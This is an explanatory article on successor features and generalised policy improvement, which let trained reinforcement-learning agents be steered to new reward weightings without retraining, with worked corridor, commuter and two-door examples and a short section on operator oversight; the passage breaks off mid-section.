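# Combining reward functions without retraining: how trained reinforcement-learning agents can be steered at run time

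## Background: agents, rewards and commands given as weights

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, calculated by a rule that a person normally sets before training begins. The trained agent then pursues only the goal that earned reward in training.

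Some researchers have looked for agents whose goal a person can change after training. One family of methods builds every goal from a few measurable quantities, called reward features, such as food collected or distance moved. A person states a new goal as a weight vector, a list of numbers that set how much each feature counts, with one number per feature. The trained agent acts on the new list immediately.

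### An agent in a corridor

In *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, an article for general readers from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) explain the idea with a simulated grid of 10 × 10 cells. The grid contains ten objects, each either coffee or food. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and when it picks up an object, another appears in a random cell.

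A single corridor of this world is small enough to work out by hand. A robot stands in cell 0. A coffee is one move to its left, in cell −1, and a portion of food four moves to its right, in cell 4. The run ends when the robot reaches the food.

The *state* is everything that affects what can happen next, which here means the robot's cell and whether the coffee is still there. The *actions* are left and right. The *dynamics* determine which state follows each action, or how likely each next state is if chance plays a part. The *reward* is 1 for picking up the coffee or the food and 0 for every other move. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts in full on the first move, is multiplied by 0.9 on the second and by 0.81 on the third.

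A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state. "Always go right" is a policy, though not a clever one. To judge it, one computes *action values*. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

R₁ is the reward for the action a, R₂ is the reward for the next move, and so on. E is the average over anything random. In cell 0, going right brings the food on the fourth move, so its value is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Going left brings the coffee at once, and then "always go right" takes the robot to the food on the sixth move overall, so the value of going left is 1 + 0.9⁵, or about 1.59.

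*Policy improvement* means switching to the action with the highest action value in every state. Richard Bellman's policy improvement theorem guarantees that the new policy does at least as well as the old one from every state. In the corridor, after this change, the robot in cell 0 goes left, collects the coffee and then turns round for the food.

One round of improvement does not always find the best policy. When a robot starts in cell 1 with the coffee still in place, going right is worth 0.81 and going left only about 0.66, so the robot still moves away from the coffee under the improved policy. The value of going left is so low because it assumes that the robot goes left once and then always right, which never reaches the coffee. Under the improved policy, the same step left is worth about 1.43, so after a second round of improvement the robot goes left. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms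 alternate between evaluating and improving a policy in this way, but they estimate the action values from experience, often with a neural network.

### When the goal changes

Suppose the robot's owner now wants the coffee left alone and sets the reward for coffee to −1. The agent has stored a value of 1.59 for going left, which is the sum of 1 for coffee and 0.59 for food. But it stored only the total, which can't be split back into those parts, so the agent has to learn again.

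An agent is traditionally assumed to start learning with no prior knowledge of the environment or the task, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Learning this way can be slow. In 2020 Barreto and colleagues estimated that an agent typically needed the equivalent of several weeks of uninterrupted play to learn a single Atari game. Training in advance for every possible goal is not feasible either, because the weights can take infinitely many values. Even if the agent can only be told to seek, avoid or ignore each of m resources, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues calculate in *The Option Keyboard* (2021) that there are 3^m possible goals, or 59,049 for ten resources.

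There is more structure to use, though, if the goals resemble each other. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for a move from state s to state s′ by action a as

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φ_d w_d

where φ is the list of d reward features and w the weight vector. In the corridor, φ₁ is 1 when the robot picks up coffee and φ₂ is 1 when it picks up food. The owner's change of mind is a change from w = (1, 1) to w = (−1, 1). The corridor, the robot's movements and the features all stay the same. A *task*, in this literature, is one such reward function in an environment whose dynamics do not change.

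Many situations fit this description. Barreto and colleagues mention an animal that is sometimes thirsty and sometimes hungry, and a producer whose production line is stable while the prices of its goods fluctuate. The hope is to train an agent on a few weight vectors, such as (1, 0) for coffee only and (0, 1) for food only, and then give it any other weights as a command. These could tell it to seek both equally, mostly food, or food while avoiding coffee.

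The formula can represent any reward function, because a designer can always add that function as a feature. Once the list of features is fixed, however, w can express only the rewards in their *span*, meaning those that are exactly a weighted sum of the features. A method that compresses arbitrary reward functions into a fixed-length vector has the same limit. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the result is necessarily an approximation, since reward functions carry more information than such a vector can hold.

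Researchers call an agent *zero-shot* if it can act on a new reward function without further training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) also rules out planning and "substantial computation" once the new reward is known. An agent that has learned a model of its environment's dynamics can plan for any reward without further training, by trying out courses of action in the model and picking the best one. But the search can be slow, and the model is hard to learn in a complicated environment. Di Ventura and colleagues exclude both planning and fine-tuning on the ground that they produce policies not already captured by the agent's training.

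Di Ventura and colleagues acknowledge that the field has never fixed how much computation counts as "substantial". They propose a strict test, which requires that the computation needed to obtain the new policy not grow with the number of behaviours the agent has stored. A single network that takes the weights as an input passes this test, while an agent that compares all its stored policies under the new weights fails it, although common usage still counts such methods as zero-shot. For an agent with a dozen stored policies the difference hardly matters, and the looser usage (no further training, no planning) is more convenient.

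The agent also needs the weights w. A person can enter them directly. If the agent has only samples of the new reward, it must first fit the weights to those samples, which is an ordinary regression problem and usually far easier than learning a policy.

### What "combining" can mean

Someone who wants a mixture of two skills an agent has learned could mix at least three things: the policies, the value functions and the rewards.

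Mixing policies is the most direct way to combine skills. The agent might choose between two policies with equal probability, or an engineer might average the parameters of the two networks. Barreto and colleagues, in *The Option Keyboard*, object that this ignores what the skills are for. Their example is a robot with two good ways of grasping the same object. If its hand switches between the two grasps from moment to moment, it may well miss the object, even though each grasp works alone and both have the same purpose.

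Adding value functions seems to repair this, since values do reflect goals. The agent scores each action by its value to the coffee-seeking policy plus its value to the food-seeking policy. The trouble is that the two numbers belong to two different futures. Say that a room on the left holds a coffee and a meal, each worth 1, but the robot can take only one of them, while a room on the right holds a smaller coffee and a smaller meal, worth 0.8 each, and the robot can take both. Leaving discounting aside, going left scores 1 for coffee and 1 for food, 2 in all, and going right scores 1.6. The robot goes left and ends up with 1. (Adding up the values of *one* policy under several rewards is a different matter. There the future is the same in every term, and the sum is exact.)

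Adding rewards avoids both problems because it changes the goal first and then finds behaviour to suit it. If both grasping skills have the reward "object in hand", their sum is twice that reward, and the best policy stays the same. Barreto and colleagues use walking and grasping as an example of skills with different goals. Adding the two rewards favours doing both, especially at the same time, while subtracting the grasping reward from the walking reward favours walking without grasping anything.

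The argument for adding rewards applies to rewards that describe outcomes, not to rewards that specify actions. Barreto and colleagues also show that one can write a reward for any deterministic policy by giving 0 for the action the policy would choose and a negative number for every other action. Adding two such rewards, one for each grasp, brings back the failed grasp. Wherever the two policies differ, both of their actions get the same total reward, so the robot has little reason to finish the grasp it has begun. Even when rewards describe outcomes, adding them doesn't guarantee that both outcomes happen. A robot that walks very well and never grasps anything can score higher than one that does a bit of each. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that combining policies should have advantages of its own.

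The larger, practical difficulty is that a sum of rewards only defines a goal, and finding a good policy for a new goal requires the slow learning that combining rewards was meant to avoid. An agent can act immediately on mixed policies or added value functions, but adding rewards needs a further method to turn the new reward into behaviour.

### Where the idea came from

The parts of that device existed before anyone combined them. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed representing each state by the states that tend to follow it. In this "successor representation", the agent stores how often, with discounting, it expects to visit each state under its policy. Multiplying these counts by the reward for each state and adding the results gives the policy's value under that reward. Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues (2008), in *Transfer in Variable-Reward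 Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks that share their dynamics and differ only in the weights on a set of reward features. Their agent kept its solutions to earlier tasks, picked the best one for the new weights and trained it further, so it was not zero-shot. Starting from an old policy could even hurt: in a strategy game, they found that it held back the plain version of their learner when there was only one earlier task to draw on. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, who first posted their paper in 2016, extended Dayan's representation to reward features, under the name *successor features*, and let the agent compare its stored policies in every state instead of only once at the start. In a workshop talk the same year, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, compared an ordinary agent to a pianist who plays one key at a time, with every note equally long.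 To make music, the agent would need chords and notes of any length. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues based their *option keyboard* on this analogy, using weight vectors as the chords.

### Steering and oversight

*Run-time steering* means changing an agent's weight vector after training has ended. The *operator* is the person who changes it. The reward features and everything the agent has learned stay the same, and the agent's behaviour changes from its next action on.

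In the papers behind these methods, the new weights mostly come from a shift in prices or appetites, regression on observed rewards, or a second learning program that picks them. The mathematics is the same when an operator supplies the weights, but an operator usually has a behaviour in mind and must guess which weights will produce it. That guess can be wrong even when the agent maximises the stated reward perfectly.

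*Human oversight* is the ability to foresee what an agent will do, monitor what it is doing, correct it and stop it. Steering by weights is mainly a way to correct the agent. To foresee its behavior, the operator also needs a forecast of what it will do under the new weights before sending them. The reward features let the operator monitor only what they measure, so a count of coffees and meals does not change when the robot knocks over a vase.

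The robot keeps moving even when every weight is set to zero. With w = (0, 0), every reward in the corridor is zero, so every action value is zero too. Left and right are then tied, and the robot moves according to whatever rule breaks ties. In one of their experiments, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues left the all-zero vector out of the set of commands. An operator who wants to halt the robot needs either a separate switch, or both a reward feature for movement that can take a negative weight and an agent that has learned to stand still.

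## Successor features: scoring one behaviour under any weighting

The robot in the corridor had to learn again because it had stored only a single number, 1.59, for going left. Successor features replace that number with a list that has one entry per reward feature. Under the policy "always go right", the list for going left from cell 0 is (1, 0.59). The 1 is for getting coffee immediately, and the 0.59 is the discounted value of reaching food on the sixth move. The list for going right is (0, 0.73). When the owner changes the weights from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), the robot only has to multiply each entry by its new weight and add the results. Going left now scores −1 + 0.59 = −0.41 and going right scores 0.73, so the robot goes right and avoids the coffee.

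### From the reward to the value

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, suggest thinking of reward features as "salient events" that an agent may find desirable or undesirable. Every move produces a list φ of these features, and the reward for the move is φ·w. Write φ⁽¹⁾ for the list on the first move, φ⁽²⁾ for the list on the second, and so on. The action value of a policy π under the weights w is then

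Q^π(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

= E[φ⁽¹⁾·w + γφ⁽²⁾·w + γ²φ⁽³⁾·w + …]

= E[φ⁽¹⁾ + γφ⁽²⁾ + γ²φ⁽³⁾ + …]·w

= ψ^π(s, a)·w

The second line replaces each reward with its weighted sum. The third takes w outside the brackets, which works because w is the same on every move. The brackets now contain the expected discounted total of each reward feature if the agent takes action a and then follows π. These totals are the *successor features*, ψ. They don't include the weights, so the same ψ gives the exact value of π for every w, including negative weights. However, the discount factor is built into ψ, so an agent that has learned ψ with γ = 0.9 can't use it to find values for γ = 0.99.

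An agent can learn ψ in the same way as it learns ordinary action values, because ψ satisfies the same kind of equation, known as a Bellman equation:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ^π(s′, π(s′))]

The totals from here on are the features of this move plus the discounted totals from the next state on. In the corridor, going left from cell 0 yields (1, 0) and puts the robot in cell −1, where the list for going right is (0, 0.656). Adding 0.9 times that list gives (1, 0.59) again. A robot that doesn't know the dynamics can compare the two sides of the equation after every move and shift its stored list a little towards the right-hand side. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard method for action values, with each feature in turn taking the place of the reward. (Researchers call any signal that an agent sums over time like this a *cumulant*.)

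Each error in ψ is multiplied by its weight in the score. If every entry is within 0.1 of the truth and the sizes of the weights add up to 10, the score can be wrong by as much as 1. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) gives a number of recorded moves that is enough to make the estimate accurate for all weight vectors up to a given total size at once. In one of its examples, a stock-keeping system has a fixed rule for reordering, and the manager can change the weights on the costs after collecting the data and evaluate the rule again without new data.

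### The commute to work

The DeepMind article by Barreto and colleagues explains the arithmetic with a commuter who always buys coffee on the way to the office. One route has length 4 and passes a café with decent coffee (scored 3) and good food (scored 5), so the route's list is (4, 3, 5).

When the commuter is in a hurry and has already had breakfast, distance counts one and a half times as much as coffee, and food doesn't count. The weights are (−1.5, 1, 0), with distance negative because a longer walk is worse, and the route scores −6 + 3 + 0 = −3. On a hungry day, food counts as much as coffee, so the weights are (−1.5, 1, 1) and the same route scores −6 + 3 + 5 = 2. The commuter can calculate the new score without walking the route again or learning anything new about it.

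This step, finding the value of a known policy under many reward functions, is called *generalised policy evaluation*, or GPE. With three ways to leave home and three features, the agent stores nine numbers there, where an ordinary agent would store three. The agent must have learned the food scores before the first day the commuter is hungry. If it never tracked traffic noise, for example, a commuter who starts to care about noise has no weight to set.

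A route represents a policy here, but Barreto and colleagues note that the two are interchangeable only if nothing is random. If a road is sometimes closed, a policy must also specify what to do then, and its successor features are averages over the days when the road is open and the days when it is closed.

### Where the weights come from

The commuter sets the weights by hand. An agent that has to fit them to sampled rewards usually does so by least squares, which picks the w that minimises the average of

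(r − φ·w)²

over the sampled moves. In the corridor two samples are enough: a coffee with reward −1 and a portion of food with reward 1 give w = (−1, 1). If the samples contain no food, every food weight fits them equally well.

Least squares always returns some weights, even when no weighted sum fits the reward. *Successor Feature Representations*, a paper from 2021, gives the example of a reward that peaks at a preferred amount a of a feature φ, exp(−(φ − a)²). Suppose φ is a robot's speed and a is 1. At speeds of 0, 1 and 2, the true rewards are 0.37, 1 and 0.37. If the agent has seen each speed equally often, the best single weight is about 0.35, which gives fitted rewards of 0, 0.35 and 0.69. The fitted reward is therefore highest at speed 2 instead of the preferred speed of 1. A designer who foresees the problem can replace the speed with three features, one for each range of speeds,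 so that the weights can express the preference exactly.

Small errors in the fit also add up over time. If the fitted reward is off by at most δ on each move, the value of a policy can be off by as much as δ/(1 − γ), which is ten times δ when γ = 0.9.

### Training rewards as features

Someone still has to supply φ. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues showed in 2018 that the rewards from training can do the job. Suppose that d unknown features lie behind D training tasks. Stack the tasks' weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W, and the list of training rewards on any move is r = Wφ. If at least d of the tasks are linearly independent, meaning that none of these d rewards is a weighted sum of the others, one can solve for the features:

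φ = W†r, where W† = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ

Any reward that is a weighted sum of the features is then also a weighted sum of the training rewards, so r can replace φ and still express every such reward.

Suppose the corridor robot has trained on two tasks, "coffee and food", with weights (1, 1), and "food but no coffee", with weights (−1, 1). It was never given coffee as a separate quantity. It has stored the value of going left from cell 0 and then following "always go right", which is 1.59 under the first training reward and −0.41 under the second. The new task "coffee only" is half the first reward minus half the second, so its value is 0.5 × 1.59 − 0.5 × (−0.41) = 1, the same as the coffee entry from before.

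Each entry of ψ is now an ordinary action value, that of one stored policy under one training reward. Barreto and colleagues argue that this makes the method more stable with deep neural networks, because the agent no longer has to discover abstract features. The designer also gets a more intuitive question to answer, namely whether the tasks of interest are roughly weighted sums of the training tasks. Barreto and colleagues note a drawback, which is that the number of features is now tied to the number of training tasks, whereas with separate features an agent could use data from many tasks to estimate a few features well.

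The weights also become harder for a person to set, because "coffee only" is now (0.5, −0.5) rather than the more obvious (1, 0).

### Three close relatives

Dayan's original successor representation is the special case with one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. It can represent any reward that depends on the state, but the 10 × 10 grid with ten objects would need a list of more than a billion billion features, one for each arrangement of robot, coffee and food. Two features are enough if people will only ever want to weigh coffee and food. Barreto and colleagues pointed out more generally in 2016 that the list never needs more entries than there are transitions with a reward.

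An agent with a *world model*, a learned model of the environment's dynamics, can plan for any reward, given time. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review that also covers neuroscience, contrasts this with stored predictions such as successor features, which let the agent act quickly by answering certain questions in advance but discard other information. For example, a food entry of 0.59 could mean that food is certain on the sixth move or that there is a 59% chance of food on the first.

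The stored totals also depend on the dynamics along the whole path. If someone blocks the corridor between cells 2 and 3, a world model needs correcting only at that point, but the food entry for "always go right" becomes wrong in every cell to the left of the blockage. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to changed dynamics, provided that the new dynamics are a weighted mixture of known components. In its grid experiments, the agent reached 93.6% policy accuracy on unseen combinations of reward and dynamics, compared with 86.7% for a baseline that allows only for changed rewards. However, when the agent applies totals learned under one set of dynamics to another, the calculation is exact only for the first move.

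A *goal-conditioned value function* takes a target, usually a state to reach, as an extra input. It outputs the value of the best behaviour for that target, so the behaviour changes with the goal. Di Ventura and colleagues class it as a "direct" method because the network outputs the value itself and doesn't represent behaviour and reward separately. Such a network can estimate how good the best way to the kitchen is, but not how much coffee the robot would pick up on the way there, which successor features can be used to calculate. Its accuracy for a target outside its training set depends on how well it generalises, while ψ·w is exact for any weights as long as ψ is.

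### One list, one policy

Successor features give the value of a policy that the agent already has. Even a perfectly accurate ψ may not identify the best policy for the new weights.

The robot that started in cell 1 and ignored the coffee is an example. Under "always go right", its list is (0, 0.81) for going right and (0, 0.66) for going left. Both coffee entries are zero, so the robot will still walk away from the coffee even if the owner raises the weight on it to a million.

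In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) object mainly to this dependence on the policy. They compare two small tasks in which the agent moves to a fork and chooses between actions a and b. The first task gives a reward of 1 for choosing a at the fork, and the second gives 1 for choosing b. The best policies differ only at the fork, but the successor features of the state before it also differ, because they include what happens later. They conclude that successor features do not transfer between optimal policies. In the workshop slides *Transfer learning using successor state features*, Lehnert (2017) writes that the old representation "only initializes policy search".

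The fork on its own is a fairly mild case, because an agent with accurate successor features for both actions there will calculate that b now yields 1 and switch to it. Problems start when reaching the new reward takes more than one departure from the old policy, as reaching the coffee from cell 1 does.

Lehnert and colleagues also tested an agent on a 10 × 10 grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell. The agent kept a single ψ and went on adjusting both ψ and w after each change of goal. When the goal moved to another corner every 100 episodes, it averaged 34.5 steps per episode, against 99.5 for a comparable agent that learned ordinary action values. But the successor-feature agent went back to almost entirely random exploration after every change. In another run, where the share of random actions stayed at 30%, it learned the first goal but hit the 200-step limit when the goal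 moved to a different corner. It did well again only when a goal like the first one came back.

I would not put the whole failure down to ψ.

The agent also has to find the new goal before it can fit the new weights, and it may rarely do so because it mostly repeats its old behaviour and makes few random moves. The experiment does not separate the two causes.

The reply to the objection is to store more than one policy. Suppose the robot also has the successor features of a policy that fetches the coffee first and then the food. That policy's list for going left from cell 1 is (0.9, 0.53). With a weight of 100 on coffee it scores about 90.5, so the robot turns round. Barreto and colleagues had proposed comparing policies in this way from the start, calling it generalised policy improvement (the subject of the next section), but Lehnert and colleagues tested successor features without it.

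*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) computes the successor features of all possible policies at once. The resulting set can be used to find the best policy for any new weights. The exact computation needs an accurate model of the environment and is practical only in small environments. Another approach is to train one network that takes a description of the policy as an input. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* traces this approach through universal successor features and forward-backward representations.

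### Features that nobody chose

A robot that sees only camera images isn't given a count of coffees, so many researchers have the agent learn φ as well. In the 2016 paper, Barreto and colleagues tested this in a simulation of four rooms, where the agent collected three kinds of objects whose rewards changed from task to task. One version of the agent received the exact features. Others learned features from the first 20 tasks' data by finding a few quantities whose weighted sums reproduced the rewards, and these versions reached good performance sooner. According to the paper, this may be because the learned features were active almost everywhere, while the exact ones give the agent little to learn from between objects.

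Learning φ and ψ together can also produce useless features, as Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*. If a network adjusts both only to satisfy the Bellman equation, it can set φ to 0.1 and ψ to 1 in every state. With γ = 0.9, the error is zero because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, but the agent can't use the features to tell states apart. Chua and colleagues prevent this by training the network on rewards, so that φ·w has to predict the reward and ψ·w the action value. Constant features can't do this when rewards vary. They consider learned features necessary because, in their view, hand-crafted ones cannot scale to real applications.

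*Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (Grimm, Higgins and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns features without any rewards. The agent first explores and compresses what it sees into k "disentangled" quantities, which are meant to be aspects of the world that can change independently, such as an object's horizontal position, vertical position and colour. It divides the range of each quantity into m bins and creates one feature per bin, equal to 1 when the quantity falls in that bin. It then learns one policy for each of the km features, along with each policy's successor features for all km features. When the agent is later given a reward, it finds the weights by linear regression.

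If the agent can control each quantity without disturbing the others, the km policies are enough to achieve at least (m + 1)^k goals. The extra 1 is for goals in which a quantity doesn't matter. Three quantities with ten bins each take 30 policies and cover 1,331 goals. The guarantee applies only to goals in which the order of steps doesn't matter. Grimm and colleagues say this includes tidying toys into a box but not cooking a meal.

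They also conjecture that disentangled features match the terms people naturally use to describe tasks. If so, someone could inspect the features, label them and set the weights by hand. Training on rewards doesn't guarantee such features, because any invertible mixture of good features, with the weights adjusted to match, predicts every reward equally well. Training therefore doesn't favour separate "coffee" and "food" features over two blends of them.

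An operator who doesn't know what the features represent can't set the weights by hand. The operator must instead supply examples of reward and fit the weights by regression, but those weights are as hard to check as the features. If all the coffee in the examples was in one corner of the room, the fitted weights may reward being in that corner, and the operator couldn't tell this from a list of unlabelled numbers.

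## Generalised policy improvement: building a new behaviour from stored ones

An agent that has stored several policies, each with its successor features, can score all of them under new weights in a few multiplications. It could then pick the policy with the highest score and follow it to the end. *Generalised policy improvement*, or GPI, gets more out of the same numbers, because the agent repeats the comparison in every state and compares single actions instead of whole policies. Barreto and colleagues introduced the rule in their 2016 paper on successor features:

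π(s) = argmax_a max_i ψ^{πᵢ}(s, a)·w

For each action a, the agent calculates the value ψ·w under each stored policy πᵢ. The action's score is the highest of these values, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. In a grid with four actions, two stored policies and two reward features, this takes 16 multiplications per move.

The commuter can find a new route this way. Besides café A, described earlier, there is a café B with better coffee (5) and worse food (3). The commuter knows three routes: one through each café, and a longer one that goes through the park to café A, then to café B and on to the office. On a hungry day, with the weights (−1.5, 1, 1), the best plan is to walk straight to café A, then to café B, then to work. The commuter doesn't already know this route, but GPI finds it, as Barreto and colleagues explain in the DeepMind article. At home, the direct route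 through café A scores highest, so the commuter sets off along it. At café A the commuter compares again, and following the rest of the park route through café B now scores higher than going straight to work.

The combined policy can take an action that no stored policy would take (McGill University lecture slides, *General Value Functions, General Policy Evaluation and General Policy Improvement*, 2024). The corridor robot did this when it went left for the coffee.

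### At least as good as every stored policy

Barreto and colleagues proved that, under the reward defined by the new weights, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. The proof uses Q_max(s, a), the highest value of action a in state s under any stored policy, and first assumes that all the stored values are exact.

Imagine a robot that takes action a, makes one GPI choice in the next state s′, and then follows whichever stored policy had the winning score. Its value is

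E[r + γ max_b Q_max(s′, b)]

The maximum is over all actions and all stored policies, so it can't be lower than the value of following any one stored policy πᵢ in s′. The expression is therefore at least E[r + γQ^{πᵢ}(s′, πᵢ(s′))], which equals Q^{πᵢ}(s, a). Since this holds for every i, making one GPI choice before handing over to a stored policy never lowers the value. By the same argument, two GPI choices are at least as good as one, and three are at least as good as two. In the limit the robot never hands over, and its value is that of the combined policy.

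In practice the stored values come from neural networks and contain errors. If every one of them is within ε of the truth, the theorem becomes

Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q^{πᵢ}(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The factor of 2 arises because the agent may choose an action whose value it overestimates by ε over one whose value it underestimates by ε, and so lose up to 2ε on a single choice. If it did this on every move, the discounted losses could total 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ = 0.9 and 40ε when γ = 0.95. The same loss is possible in ordinary policy improvement with a single policy.

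ε has to cover the worst error in any stored policy, even though the number of policies does not appear in the formula. Taking a maximum also tends to select overestimates, so one badly trained policy whose values are too high can determine what the agent does. Barreto and colleagues were aware of this, and in one of their experiments the agent kept correcting whichever successor features had given the highest value. An agent cannot make these corrections if an operator steers it without further training.

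If one stored policy is best in some states and another is best elsewhere, the combined policy is strictly better than each of them from at least one state. If a single policy is best everywhere, GPI reduces to ordinary policy improvement. The combined policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as every stored policy, but this guarantee is of little use when all of them perform very badly on the new goal. Bounding how far the combined policy is from the best possible behaviour requires further assumptions, which a later section gives.

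With successor features, evaluating a stored policy on a new goal takes only a weighted sum, while each round of ordinary improvement requires the agent to learn the values of a new policy. This difference answers an objection that Barreto and colleagues raise to their own rule. Without successor features, evaluating n old policies, all of which may be mediocre on the new goal, would take as much effort as n rounds of ordinary improvement on that goal, and there would be no good reason to prefer it. The agent can do only one round of GPI without further learning, because improving on the combined policy would first require learning that policy's own successor features.

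### Two doors

The following example, which ignores discounting, shows what a single round can and cannot find. A robot stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to a room with two items, of which the robot may take one. Item 1 has the features (1, 0) and item 2 has (0, 1). The right door leads to a single item with the features (0.6, 0.6). Taking an item is one action and ends the run. The robot has two stored policies, one that maximises only the first feature and one that maximises only the second.

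The owner sets the weights to (0.5, 0.5). If the robot goes left, the first policy would take item 1 and the second would take item 2, and either is worth 0.5. Going right is worth 0.6 under both policies. GPI sends the robot right, which is the best it can do. (Adding the two policies' values for their own goals would have sent it left, a mistake that the next section examines.)

The robot collects only 0.6 of the first feature, although one of its stored policies would have collected 1. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to the weighted total and not to each feature. An operator who needs a minimum amount of one feature can't rely on GPI to maintain it.

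If a third item with the features (0.8, 0.8) is added to the left room, it is worth 0.8 under the same weights, more than anything else available. GPI still sends the robot right, for 0.6. Each stored policy would pass over item 3, since item 1 has more of the first feature and item 2 has more of the second. The robot's lists for the left door therefore remain (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training both policies again would not change them.

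If someone carried the robot into the left room, however, it would take item 3. Taking an item is a single action there, so the robot scores item 3 directly, at 0.8. From outside the door, the item is two actions away, and GPI assumes that the robot will follow a stored policy after the first action, when in fact it will choose again once it is inside. The true value of going left under the combined policy is therefore 0.8, well above the 0.5 that the robot calculates. This is consistent with the theorem, but the robot never discovers the higher value.

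The mistake occurs only for some weights:

| Weights | Score for left | Score for right | What the robot takes | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.6 | the right-hand item, worth 0.6 | item 3, worth 0.8 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.6 | item 3, worth 0.8 | item 3, worth 0.8 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.6 | item 1, worth 0.9 | item 1, worth 0.9 |

With weights of (0.7, 0.3), the robot goes left for item 1 but, once in the room, takes item 3, which scores higher. If the weights always add up to 1, the robot goes wrong only when the first weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. If an operator raised the first weight from 0.5 to 0.7, the robot would therefore collect more of both features, 0.8 of each instead of 0.6, even though the second weight had fallen.

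The commuter has the same problem. Barreto and colleagues point out that without the stored park route, the agent would never go from café A to café B, because no other stored policy connects them. For preferences that involve only distance and coffee, the two simple routes are always enough to find the best route.

*Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* uses this gap to distinguish two models of how people choose. In its tasks, an agent that applies GPI to every policy it tried during training makes the same choices as one that plans from scratch. An agent that applies GPI only to the policies that were best in training chooses differently on some new tasks, because it never evaluates an option that was second best for every old goal.

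### Learning through a long run of tasks

Barreto and colleagues first tested GPI in their simulation of four rooms. The agent started in one room and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the farthest one. It could also pick up twelve objects of three types. Each type had a reward between −1 and 1, and the experimenters drew new rewards at random every 20,000 moves, for 250 tasks in all. At each change, the agent stored its current successor features and started a new set. By the end it was choosing among up to 250 policies.

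Barreto and colleagues compared this agent with two others. One used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the action values of the best policy, and learned every task from scratch. The other used probabilistic policy reuse, which also kept all its old policies. At the start of each episode, it picked one of them at random, favouring those that had earned more, and followed it on some of the moves. Policy reuse earned roughly twice the average return of Q-learning, and the agent with GPI earned more than twice the average return of policy reuse.

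This large advantage doesn't measure zero-shot behaviour, because the GPI agent kept learning throughout each task and had to work out the weights from the rewards it received. The result therefore combines a better start with faster learning afterwards. The GPI agent can also calculate how good an old policy is for the new task, whereas policy reuse has to try it out. In addition, the GPI agent compares policies in every state, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each difference.

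### Goals that the agent never trained for

In the same paper, Barreto and colleagues tested the method on goals that the agent had not practised. A simulated robot arm with two joints had to move its tip to one of twelve targets, and the agent trained on only four of them. As it learned to reach one training target, it also got better at reaching all the others, including the eight test targets. On the training targets, it quickly came close to the best possible result.

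The features made this task easier than it sounds. Each of the twelve features was the negative distance to one target, so during training the agent was already predicting how far each of its four policies would leave the arm from every test target. It had never trained a policy to reach those targets, but the designers had anticipated every goal in the test and given each one its own feature. The experiment is good evidence that GPI can build new movements out of old ones, but much weaker evidence that it can handle goals nobody anticipated.

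The 2018 experiment by Barreto and colleagues demanded much more of the agent's perception. The agent was in a three-dimensional room with five televisions, five balls, five hats and five balloons, and saw only an 84 × 84 image of what lay in front of it. It picked up an object by bumping into it, and another of the same type then appeared elsewhere in the room. Each episode lasted one minute. All the training rewards were positive or zero, so the agent had learned to collect objects but never to avoid them. Some of the test tasks included negative rewards. In one, for example, the agent had to collect one type of object and avoid another.

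The agent performed well on the test tasks almost immediately because it only had to fit the weights to the rewards. This took very little time compared with ordinary training, which needs hundreds of millions of moves in this domain. The agent also did well when some rewards were negative, in some cases considerably better than the agents that learned those tasks directly.

On some tasks those other agents eventually caught up with it or overtook it, as one would expect if GPI finds a good policy but not always the best one. Barreto and colleagues also tried a version that gathered data using the GPI behaviour at first and trained an extra policy for the new task. This version beat the others on almost all the tasks. An operator who is able to do further training can therefore use the combined policy as a good starting point.

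### Avoiding food on command

The clearest numbers come from the 10 × 10 grid of coffee and food. In *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates* (2020), the research paper behind the DeepMind article, Barreto, Hou and colleagues trained one policy to seek coffee, with the weights (1, 0), and one to seek food, with (0, 1). Each policy ignored the other kind of object. They then set the weights to (1, −1) to make the agent seek coffee and avoid food.

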